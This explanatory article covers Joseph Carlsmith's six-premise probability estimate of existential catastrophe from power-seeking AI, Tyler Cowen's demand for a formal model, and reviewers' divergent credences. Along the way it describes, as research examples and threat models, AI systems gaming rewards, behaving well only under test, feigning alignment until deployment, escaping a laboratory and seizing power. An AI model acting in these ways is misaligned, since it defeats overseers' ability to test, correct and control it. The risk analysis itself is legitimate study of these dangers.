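# Probability Decompositions of AI Takeover Risk and the Demand for a Formal Model

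## The 2023 demand for a model and the answer that one already existed

A probability decomposition estimates how likely an event is by splitting it into separate claims, or premises, giving each a probability and combining the results. Engineers have long estimated the chance of a reactor accident this way. In work on artificial intelligence, the event is usually a takeover, in which AI systems that people no longer control gain power over humanity and keep it. The best-known decomposition of this event is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written while he worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It divided the route to a catastrophic takeover into six premises and arrived at a probability of about 5 per cent by 2070.

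Two years later the economist Tyler Cowen, of George Mason University, complained that nobody had produced a model of how AI could bring about such a disaster. Some people replied that Carlsmith had. They disagree partly about the word "model" and partly about how far to trust a number that comes from multiplying judgements.

### Cowen's challenge

Cowen first put the challenge to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who had argued in a paper that natural selection would probably favour AIs over humans and who put the probability of doom above 80 per cent. Cowen responded in early April 2023 with *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He could not see why Hendrycks found the paper so persuasive. He conceded that many of his own papers were strings of verbal arguments, but evolutionary biology and economics are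 full of formal models, and he asked why Hendrycks had not used one before reaching so extreme a conclusion.

He also named two assumptions that he wanted any such model to contain. The first was that people keep and recommend the AIs that please them, so selection pushes AIs towards pleasing people, at least early on. The second was that humans can offer AIs the kind of contract economists study in the principal-agent problem, where an employer who cannot watch everything sets the rewards so that the employee gains by doing the work. Cowen thought an AI that dislikes risk would shirk too much under such a contract but would still do a fair amount of work in many cases, and that people might stop investing in it if it shirked altogether. Anyone who makes both assumptions must explain what goes wrong for ruthless AIs to spread anyway, and Cowen found that explanation missing from Hendrycks's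 paper.

Later in April, Cowen widened the search to the whole field. For Marginal Revolution's *This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (2023), he asked the language model GPT-4 for the leading refereed paper on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can). The paper had to contain a formal model or a calibration, meaning a model with parameters set to fit real figures, and support the conclusion that the risk is fairly high. GPT-4 returned a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, with the caveat that neither quite fitted. Cowen took this to mean that no such paper existed. A chatbot's output is weak evidence about a literature, but he had also asked several people who ought to know, and none of them named one.

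In May Cowen took the complaint to EconTalk, the podcast of the economist Russ Roberts. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) quotes the show's description of the episode, in which people worried about AI risk "need to make a more convincing case for their concerns". On air he said more bluntly that after 20 years or so of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done", as excerpted in the forum post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk).

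He wanted a paper that stated its assumptions explicitly, so that a reader could inspect and dispute them, and that showed how the pieces fit together to produce the disaster. People could then test it against data, as they had done with models of COVID and of the climate, whether or not they liked those models. He also wanted it submitted to a journal, *Nature* or *Science* if possible and a lesser one if not, with the referee reports online for everyone to judge. He argued that if the risk is 30 per cent or more, somebody should be able to model the basic mechanics, and he invited young readers to ask themselves what they would infer from the lack of such a paper. He did not say that the lack of one made the fears false. A paper can meet some of these demands without meeting the others. A journal may publish a careful argument that contains no model, and there may be no data for testing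 a formal model of an event without precedent.

### The replies

Some people thought the request was misconceived. Richard Ngo, who worked on the governance team at OpenAI, partly agreed with it in a comment that Cowen reprinted in the Marginal Revolution post *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023). Ngo said that researchers on AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, had neglected to write formal papers, and that he knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. But he doubted that a formal model would shed much light. He wanted to establish power-seeking by misaligned AI as a credible scientific hypothesis. He thought most people who find it credible would agree that investigating it should be a priority, whether they put the chance nearer 10 per cent or nearer 90.

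A commenter under *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* went further and called any mathematical modelling at this stage a pretence of knowledge. The commenter argued that nobody knows which technical paths are open, whether they lead to AGI or what such a system would want, and that equations would only hide this ignorance. The objection applies equally to Carlsmith's percentages and the equations Cowen had in mind, and the commenter also dismissed the "numbers war" between people who say 1, 10 and 99 per cent.

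Others thought that what Cowen wanted, or something close to it, already existed. On 4 April, in a response to the post about Hendrycks, New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023) brought up a "Drake equation" for AI doom that the blogger Rohit Krishnan had set out the previous December. The original Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying factors such as the share of stars with planets and the share of planets with life. Under the forum post about the podcast, one commenter suggested "the Carlsmith model" and linked to the report. The commenter doubted that Cowen would like the model, and said that it was not very complicated and that it was conjunctive, "which does not feel fitting for AI X-risk".

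In June 2023, on a different thread, someone had pointed to economic models of when AI might automate most work, and had met the objection that those models stop at the transformation of the economy and don't reach the point where AI kills anybody. Another commenter answered that simple game-theoretic models and Carlsmith's six-step argument covered that part, and was puzzled about what Cowen wanted that differed in kind from all of these. A participant in the same discussion suggested that a numbered argument suits analytic philosophers, because one can ask them which premise they deny, and that perhaps nobody had yet made the case in a form that suits economists.

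Cowen already knew the report. The April post about GPT-4, as it appears in the monthly archive of Marginal Revolution (2023), has an addendum that links to the report among papers he had looked at and ruled out.

Carlsmith also had not written the report for economists, though people were offering it to one. He was a philosopher by training who worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. In 2021 that organization researched where to give away money that came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, and risk from advanced AI was one of its concerns. Carlsmith warned readers that his job and friendships had selected him heavily for worry about the subject. He said he mainly hoped to lay out the arguments so that people could disagree productively, not to push a particular number. He also set out to avoid relying on models of "utility function maximization",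 which treat an agent as ranking all outcomes on one scale and picking the best it can get, although economists build most of their models this way.

### Existential catastrophe, credence and the chain rule

Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, which he defined as an event that drastically and lastingly reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction counts, and so can a world in which people survive but have no say in what happens. He adapted the idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith acknowledged that "open" is hard to define precisely. If a future is open whenever someone could choose it, even a permanent tyranny leaves good futures open, since the tyrants could always relent. Defining a catastrophe as a large fall in the future's expected value,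 the average over all possible futures weighted by their probability, has a different problem. Learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought would then qualify, although nothing had happened. Carlsmith told readers to substitute their own definition if they preferred one. His sixth premise is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Because this premise is separate from the definition of takeover, a reader who expects the AI systems to make good use of the future can reject it.

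The probabilities in such an argument are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, stated as probabilities. Someone whose credence in a claim is 65 per cent should think 65 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim turns out true. People can have credences about events that have never happened, because credences do not require a record of similar cases, and two informed people can hold very different ones. Martin, Chrisman and Englander (2023) turned Carlsmith's argument into interactive software in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They observe that two meteorologists would seldom give 15 and 80 per cent chances of rain for the same day, while experts on AI risk often differ by that much on the same question.

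Carlsmith gives every premise after his first a conditional probability, which is the probability of a claim assuming that certain other claims are true. His first premise is that building AI systems of a certain powerful kind will be possible and affordable. His second is that there will be strong incentives to build them, and he marks it with a vertical bar and the number of the first premise. The reader therefore estimates how likely strong incentives would be if such systems could be built, since the probability of the first premise already accounts for whether they can be.

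To get the probability that several claims are all true, one multiplies along the chain:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This is the chain rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. By that definition, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C given A and B) is P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). Substituting these fractions into the right-hand side cancels everything except P(A and B and C). The rule holds for any events, in any order, as long as none of the divisors is zero.

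The chain rule does not justify multiplying the separate probabilities of A, B and C as if the events were independent. Suppose a town has records for 1,000 winter days. Heavy snow fell on 100 of them, the buses stopped running on 100, and the school closed on 100. Each event has a probability of 10 per cent, so multiplying the three gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one day in 1,000 with snow, no buses and a closed school. But snow usually stops the buses, and the school usually closes when there is snow and no buses. Suppose the buses stopped on 80 of the 100 snowy days, and the school closed on 72 of those 80. The chain rule then gives 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072, or 72 days in 1,000, which is 72 times the result of multiplying the separate probabilities.

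The same mistake can also make the product too high. A commuter who drives to work on half of all days and cycles on the other half never does both on the same morning, yet the product of the two probabilities is 25 per cent. In both cases, the solution is to estimate the probability of each event given that the earlier ones have happened. This is easy with a town's records, but harder when the earlier events are technological developments that nobody has seen. Carlsmith listed the difficulty of really imagining that such events have happened as a known hazard of his method. The multiplication itself is valid, but the result can be wrong if the credences are wrong or if the outcome can come about in ways that the premises leave out.

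The forum reply's complaint that the model is conjunctive concerns those other ways. In a conjunctive model, the outcome happens only if every listed condition holds, as when a burglar has to get over a wall, past a dog and through a locked door. A disjunctive model needs only one of several conditions, as when the burglar can come in by the door, the window or the cellar. The choice between the two can affect the result more than any single probability does. Six conditions that must all hold, each with a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, give a total probability of about 26 per cent. Six independent routes, any one of which is enough, give about 74 per cent even if each has a probability of only 20 per cent.

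A single premise can also contain a disjunction. "The burglar gets into the house" is true whether he enters through the door, the window or the cellar. Carlsmith worded some of his premises this way. The fifth, on the loss of human power, covers the combined effects of all the misaligned systems in the world, so either one dominant AI or many competing ones could make it true.

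## How the 2021 report gets from six premises to 5 per cent

All six of Carlsmith's premises concern one kind of AI system, and the middle ones also depend on a particular idea of what makes such a system safe. He defined both before giving any numbers, and several of his credences look odd without the definitions.

### APS systems and practical PS-alignment

APS stands for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith had in mind scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and military or business strategy. The system does not have to be good at all of them, so the standard is lower than the usual one for AGI. He set it low on purpose and warned that some systems that meet it might pose little threat even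 in large numbers.

Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. People do this when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it. A machine counts as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well, whatever goes on inside it. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, counts as a planner, but a thermostat does not. Writing a business plan on request is not enough to make a language model a planner, because the model is not choosing its words to make the business succeed.

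A planner has strategic awareness if it models the world well enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or if somebody tried to switch it off. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

The definition of safety starts from a narrow sense of "misaligned", which covers only behaviour caused by a fault in a system's objectives. If a program built to make money on the stock market buys a share that then falls, it has failed, but it is not misaligned, because its objective was the one its designers intended. Carlsmith compared this kind of failure to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company.

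Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagined an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not trying to gain or keep power for itself. It would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers trying to remove it. A "PS-aligned" system, where "PS" stands for power-seeking, does not seek power in ways its designers did not intend.

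Carlsmith expected misaligned planners to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any objective. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. As a rudimentary example, he cited an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. The trainers rewarded only hiding and finding, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith treated instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that might not hold for real systems, and listed it as one of the places where his abstractions were most likely to mislead.

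A fully PS-aligned system would never seek power in unintended ways on any input that the laws of physics allow. A practically PS-aligned system only has to avoid doing so on the inputs it will receive. A bank clerk who would steal if the vault were open and nobody could find out, but who spends a whole career under working cameras, is practically aligned without being fully aligned. Practical alignment therefore depends partly on the surroundings, so the same AI could be practically aligned in one job but not in another.

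### Feasibility and incentives

The first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. Carlsmith gave it 65 per cent and spent little time defending the number, which came from his own view of AI progress and from other work at Open Philanthropy. That work included a model by Ajeya Cotra that compared the human brain with trends in machine learning. Its estimate of the probability of "transformative AI" by 2070 was more than 65 per cent. In April 2021 the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first publicly known AGI was 2038.

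Surveyed experts were much less consistent. Their median probability that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 was above 30 per cent or above 50 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Their median for the "full automation of labor" by the same year was 3 or 10 per cent. Carlsmith put little weight on the specific figures. He could imagine going somewhat below 65 per cent but thought anything under 10 per cent was weirdly confident, and he invited readers to use their own forecasts.

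The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, given that people can build them. Carlsmith gives it a credence of 80 per cent. He assumed from the start that there would be strong incentives to automate powerful kinds of work, so he was estimating whether the systems that do this work would need, or would end up with, both agentic planning and strategic awareness. The other 20 per cent is therefore not the chance that nobody will try to build AI agents.

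Most of the 20 per cent covers cases where other systems do the job well enough. Companies might automate research and management with collections of specialised tools that do not together form a strategic planner, or with neural networks that do not plan in the relevant sense. AI agents could be common in such a world, as long as they lacked strategic awareness or the advanced capability in Carlsmith's definition. Even if somebody built an APS system out of scientific curiosity, the premise would still be false, because there would be no strong incentive to build one.

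The word "incentives" is also broader here than in ordinary speech. In Carlsmith's example, if people pay well for tables and the cheapest way to make one uses flammable wood, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would prefer one that does not burn. Similarly, a company may want only a good weather forecast or a cure for a disease, but if the cheapest way to get it produces a strategically aware planner, the company has an incentive to build an APS system.

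He gave three reasons to expect such incentives, and put the most weight on the usefulness of planning. Running a company or a series of experiments means choosing actions for their consequences, often with little room for trial and error, and it helps to understand the people and institutions involved. The second reason is that training a general planner and then adapting it to particular jobs may be cheaper than automating the jobs one by one. The third is that planning may emerge in a system trained for something else, such as predicting text. The tables illustrate these last two reasons.

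Carlsmith weighed all this against the poor record of similar predictions. People have often argued that a machine will need the same ability humans use to do a task, and they have often been wrong. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, managed with a much narrower understanding of what is going on than one might have expected driving to require. Modular designs complicate the question further. One program could propose business plans, another could forecast their earnings, and a third could predict whether a panel of human judges would find them ethical. The whole arrangement pursues the company's profits even though no single program in it does, and Carlsmith counted it as an APS system.

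He never specified how strong the incentives have to be, so two readers could agree about everything that will happen between now and 2070 and still assign this premise different probabilities.

### Whether alignment is much harder

The third premise is that it will be much harder to build an APS system that would be practically PS-aligned if deployed than to build one that would not be, but is at least superficially attractive to deploy anyway. Carlsmith gave this premise 40 per cent.

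His case for the premise begins with how engineers set objectives. They usually reward something that correlates with what they want, and a capable system can find ways to get the reward without doing what they want. One AI, trained to race a boat and rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect reward does not guarantee the intended goals, because training selects systems that score well and does not directly choose their goals. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in the training set, a system may learn to look for green arrows and go to them even when the exit is somewhere else.

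Engineers also understand very little of what happens inside a trained neural network, and tests are a poor substitute if the system can recognise them. Carlsmith quoted an account of an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too fast. After each mutation, Ofria's program tested the mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to hold back at random some of the time, so some of the fast ones passed. Unlike these organisms, an APS system could understand what a test is, and if deployment would serve its objectives, it would have a reason to behave well until then.

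These arguments led Carlsmith to expect that full PS-alignment would be very difficult. He went no higher than 40 per cent because the premise concerns practical alignment, which leaves people many more ways to succeed. They can build narrow systems, or ones with short-term objectives that gain little from accumulating power slowly. They can limit what a system can do and make cooperation its best option. Training hard against any power-seeking they observe might also help a lot. People also had almost fifty years left to learn.

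The comparison gives a further reason to doubt the premise, because the misaligned system also has to look attractive. A system with obvious faults, such as a house-cleaning robot that kills cats, does not help to make the premise true, because nobody will buy it. A system could pass by pretending to be better aligned than it is, but Carlsmith regarded this as a fairly specific behaviour. The AI has to care about what happens after deployment, gain from it, and escape detection by people who are looking for exactly this. A misaligned system could also be deployed without such pretence. The developers might overestimate their ability to control a very profitable system, or see the danger and release it because a rival is about to release one. Carlsmith wrote that he found the relative difficulty much harder to think about than the difficulty of full alignment.

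### From a trillion dollars of damage to catastrophe

A large gap in difficulty does no harm by itself, since people might solve the harder problem or choose not to deploy the dangerous systems. The fourth premise is that some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways. Carlsmith suggested setting the threshold for high impact at more than $1 trillion of combined damage, in 2021 dollars, which could come from many smaller incidents. That is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the $770 billion he cited for the Chernobyl accident, but far below the $16 trillion that one estimate gives for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States.

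Carlsmith gave this premise 65 per cent, conditional on the earlier premises that strong incentives exist and that dangerous systems are much easier to build than safe ones. He illustrated the temptation to use such systems with a story about chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees are kept in a laboratory and will design vaccines or business strategies in return for food and entertainment, but they care nothing for people. When a pandemic breaks out, the pressure to use them is enormous. Politicians and companies that refuse their help lose to rivals that accept it. Each new use makes it more likely that the chimpanzees will find an opportunity to take what they want. Only some of the many people involved need to be reckless for the premise to hold, and Carlsmith was pessimistic about international coordination.

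The remaining 35 per cent comes partly from what he called warning shots, failures in weaker systems that people catch and correct. He expected a good number of these before any trillion-dollar failure, so the premise requires that the world see them and respond inadequately. He also thought that the misaligned systems might be too limited to do that much damage, and that companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid mistakes of this size. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, for example, cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly.

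But he did not expect warnings to be enough. Punishing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems will make fewer clumsy attempts to gain power, whether or not anyone has corrected their objectives, so people could mistake a quiet period for a solution. He noted that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and that broad agreement about climate change began to form in the 1980s, but emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote.

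The fifth premise is that the harm grows from a trillion dollars of damage to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans. Carlsmith's credence was 40 per cent. He thought it possible that a single system would improve itself within days and overpower everyone, as in some well-known stories about AI takeover. But he did not rely on this, because many competing systems could also disempower humans. He noted that chimpanzees have no power in the world even though no single human rules it.

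The case for recovery is that seeking power is easier than getting it. To get more computing power, an AI has to buy, rent, steal or make it. Some kinds of research need laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide. Defenders would have their own AI systems, and misaligned systems might interfere with each other. A serious accident could also make people more willing to limit AI. Nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and societies have largely avoided human cloning.

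Recovery could fail if capabilities grow too fast for anyone to learn from the failures. It could also fail if they grow more slowly but safe systems cost more or perform worse than risky ones, because careful actors would then be defending themselves with inferior tools. Carlsmith mentioned a middle outcome, in which people cannot remove the misaligned systems but keep a share of power alongside them. The premise is false in that case, though he doubted that such an arrangement would last.

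The last premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, has the highest credence, at 95 per cent, though Carlsmith admitted that he had not thought about it much. He did not believe that any sufficiently intelligent being would come to see what is good and pursue it, which is one argument against the premise. He gave the example of suicide chess, a variant in which the aim is to lose, and saw no reason why a program built to play it should start trying to win, or to relieve poverty, once it became intelligent enough. He left some room for the possibility that the systems would have happy lives or partly human values. He did not claim that humans have a permanent right to rule over AI. His premise covers only a loss of power that nobody chose, so it leaves open that people might one day choose to share power with AI systems.

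### The multiplication

By the chain rule, the probability that all six premises are true is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5 per cent. The table shows how the total shrinks along the way. The last column gives the probability that the chain breaks at each premise, with all the earlier ones true.

| Premise, assuming those above it | Credence | Running product | Chain breaks here |
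|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Practically aligned ones are much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
| Misaligned power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| It scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
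| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

About two-thirds of the probability goes to worlds where APS systems are not feasible by 2070 or where building aligned systems turns out not to be much harder than building misaligned ones. Carlsmith thought humanity would more likely than not recover from a trillion-dollar disaster, but recovery accounts for only about 8 percentage points because his table implies a 13.5 per cent chance that the first four premises all hold by 2070. A reader who is certain that APS systems will be feasible by then, and who accepts his other numbers, gets 7.9 per cent instead of 5.1.

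Carlsmith called the result a lower bound on the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. A misaligned system could escape from a laboratory that never meant to deploy it. The curious scientist's APS system could cause a disaster in a world without strong incentives to build one. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for these possibilities, and called the adjustment especially unprincipled. The adjustment does not cover people who use obedient AI to seize power for themselves, or catastrophes from misaligned AI that does not seek power.

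He also acknowledged that the number was unstable. His low-end and high-end estimates for the premises gave answers from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. He did not list those estimates, but credences that differ by less than a factor of two can produce that range. Six credences of 46 per cent multiply to about 1 per cent, and six of 86 per cent multiply to about 40 per cent. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He took this as another reason not to rely on the figure, and added that variation towards higher risk might be especially worrying. He also doubted the story as a whole, because it felt to him like one very specific way for things to go, and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

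### The appendix versions

The wording and number of the premises might have influenced the answer. People may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, in which case each extra premise pulls the product down. Critics call this error the multiple-stage fallacy. As a first check, Carlsmith restated the argument in an appendix with only three premises. He gave 65 per cent to APS systems becoming feasible, 35 per cent to practically aligned systems being much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones, and 20 per cent to deployed misaligned systems then disempowering humans on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6 per cent, which he again rounded to 5.

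The credence for the alignment premise is lower than in the long version because the short version leaves out the premise about strong incentives. He reasoned that a misaligned system is less likely to be attractive enough to deploy without those incentives. If strong incentives have an 80 per cent chance, and the alignment premise has a 40 per cent chance with them, then it must have only a 15 per cent chance without them for the average to be 35 per cent.

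The two versions are slightly inconsistent. Whenever all six original premises are true, so are the three in the short version, so the short version should give a probability at least as high, but it gives one half a percentage point lower. Carlsmith himself said that small differences were in the noise, and this one is smaller than the point or two he was ready to add by feel. However, if the extra stages had greatly lowered his answer, the three-premise version should have given a clearly higher probability, which it did not.

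He also turned both versions round, so that each premise describes something going well. In the short one, APS systems do not become feasible (35 per cent). If they do, alignment is not much harder (65 per cent). If it is, the misaligned systems still do not disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (80 per cent). Any one of these is enough for safety, so one adds the separate ways of being safe:

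0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.95

The positive version with six premises uses 35, 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 per cent, and also comes to about 95 per cent. Each of these numbers is 100 minus the matching number in the negative version, so the totals had to agree. The exercise can help only if seeing a claim reversed makes someone want to change a number. For example, a reader may be comfortable with a 40 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment after a trillion-dollar failure, but less comfortable with a 60 per cent chance that humanity recovers from one. Carlsmith found the cross-checking somewhat helpful but doubted that it removed much bias, since he had grown used to thinking in the original six premises. He also thought it might be worth splitting the argument into many more premises to expose conditions hidden in the existing ones, but he did not try it.

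### Later figures

In May 2022 Carlsmith wrote in a note added to the report that his estimate had risen since April 2021 to above 10 per cent. He left the six original credences in the text and did not say which had changed, or by how much. Doubling either of the 40 per cent figures would raise the product from 5.1 to 10.3 per cent, as would smaller increases spread over several premises.

Carlsmith kept the same figure in a version less than half as long, written for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. When Carlsmith (2023) announced it in March 2023, he quoted from its conclusion, which gives a number only for the overall risk. He thinks it more likely than not that powerful AI agents will become feasible within his lifetime, and expects strong incentives to create them. He finds it "quite plausible" that alignment will be difficult, and plausible that people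 will deploy the systems anyway and fail to contain them. He puts the risk that he lives to see humanity permanently disempowered at greater than 10 per cent. The deadline is now his own lifetime instead of 2070, and the outcome is disempowerment, without the separate step to existential catastrophe.

In November 2025 Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to help design the model's character. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith 2025), where he still put the chance that advanced AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits. Both this estimate and his earlier "greater than 10 per cent" give only a lower bound, so we can't tell from them whether or how his estimate changed after 2022.

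### What the numbers were for

In 2021 Carlsmith put numbers on the premises because he thought a phrase such as "significant risk" would tell readers too little about what he believed. One person may call a 2 per cent risk significant while another reserves the word for 50 per cent, and they may not notice the difference for some time. Numbers also help people find out what they disagree about. A reader who accepts all his credences except the one on the difficulty of alignment, which she puts at 80 per cent, gets a total of 10.3 per cent. A second reader who changes only the step from a trillion dollars of damage to disempowerment, which he puts at 10 per cent, gets 1.3 per cent. They don't need to argue about the date of APS systems and can discuss alignment and how well societies recover from disasters.

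This works only if people mean the same thing by each premise, and Carlsmith did not think he had worded the premises precisely enough to guarantee that. He said they were too vague for a prediction market, where someone has to rule on whether an event happened. A single reader can use one interpretation consistently, but two readers who give different probabilities for "strong incentives" may have different incentives in mind. He encouraged others to write more precise versions, but warned that a very precise premise can exclude scenarios that ought to count.

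## What the commissioned reviewers and superforecasters answered

Carlsmith hoped that a separate number for each premise would help people see where they disagreed. Open Philanthropy tried this by asking people to read the draft report and give their own credences. Twelve let it publish their answers, and their overall estimates range from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. A later group of 21 superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, worked through the same premises, and the group's final estimate was 1 per cent.

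### The questionnaire

Open Philanthropy sent each reviewer the same twenty questions. For each part of the argument, it summarised Carlsmith's reasoning in a few lines, asked whether the reviewer found it persuasive, and asked for a rough probability. Near the end, it listed Carlsmith's own six credences and asked for an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 in scenarios where all six premises are true. In the last two questions, it asked for permission to publish the answers and the reviewer's name.

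Reviewers emailed their answers to a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, who planned to pass them on to Carlsmith to help him improve the next version. Carlsmith offered to answer questions while the reviewers read, and he later wrote replies into the text of some reviews.

Four of the named reviewers are academic philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares already worked on risks from AI. The other named reviewers were the forecaster Eli Lifland, the machine-learning researcher Neel Nanda, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer in an AI research team and an academic computer scientist. An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to have it published in this form.

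Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and also solicited the reviews of his report. No reviewer could block the report or insist on a change, whereas a journal editor picks the referees and can reject a paper on their advice. Garfinkel had already given Carlsmith feedback on an earlier draft. Thorstad, who was also a reviewer, criticises this kind of arrangement in *Epistemics part 1 introduction*, part of a blog series on effective altruism, the movement to which Open Philanthropy was closely tied. He writes that reviewers commissioned by effective altruists often have few publications, lack the highest degree in their field and share the movement's outlook. That is only partly true of this group, since a third of the twelve reviewers were academic philosophers and Thorstad himself gave the lowest estimate. His criticism that such reviewers lack power does apply here.

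The review process was more open than at most journals, where readers seldom see the referees' reports. Anyone can read the objections to Carlsmith's report, many of his replies and the probability estimates. Cowen later asked for a journal submission with the referee reports posted online. These reviews are similar to such reports, although no journal commissioned them.

### Twelve sets of answers

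The table lists the reviewers from the lowest overall estimate to the highest, with Carlsmith at the end for comparison. The last column shows the product of the credences in each row.

| Reviewer | Feasible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Alignment much harder | Over $1 trillion of damage | Permanent disempowerment | Existential catastrophe | Overall answer | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
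| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | no answer | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% | – |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | 2.3% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | no answer | 2% | 1.7% |
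| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | 11% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | 44% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | – | 95% | >77% | 77% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5.1% |

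Instead of using the six steps, Soares gave 95 per cent to a premise like the one on alignment, assuming only that APS systems are feasible, and another 95 per cent to everything that follows. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but called that number much too low, partly because he distrusted the division into stages. Lifland would put the risk at 35 to 40 per cent if he counted every existential catastrophe caused by AI, and he objected to a framing that treats safety as the default outcome.

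The median of the twelve overall answers is 2.75 per cent and the mean is about 17 per cent. The mean is much higher because the answers from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares account for about 85 per cent of the total. Neither figure represents expert opinion in general, since Open Philanthropy did not choose the reviewers at random.

The reviewers had also seen Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own, which may have moved some of their answers closer to his. Of the eleven who gave a credence for strong incentives, four chose exactly 80 per cent, as he had. Aschenbrenner wrote that he would accept Carlsmith's 40 per cent on alignment and 65 per cent on large-scale damage.

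The widest disagreements are about alignment and disempowerment. Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's. Their answers differ by a factor of 750 on alignment and 190 on disempowerment, while the other four premises together account for a factor of only 14. If Thorstad had given 40 per cent to each of those two premises, as Carlsmith did, his product would have been 0.7 per cent. The same two premises also account for the largest differences between Kokotajlo and Garfinkel, whose answers are much less extreme than Thorstad's. Kokotajlo's product is 108 times Garfinkel's, with a factor of 5 from alignment, about 3 from disempowerment and 2.6 from the feasibility of APS systems.

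A reviewer could expect powerful AI soon without being pessimistic. Thorstad, for example, gave APS systems by 2070 the same probability as Levinstein did, and a higher one than Carlsmith did.

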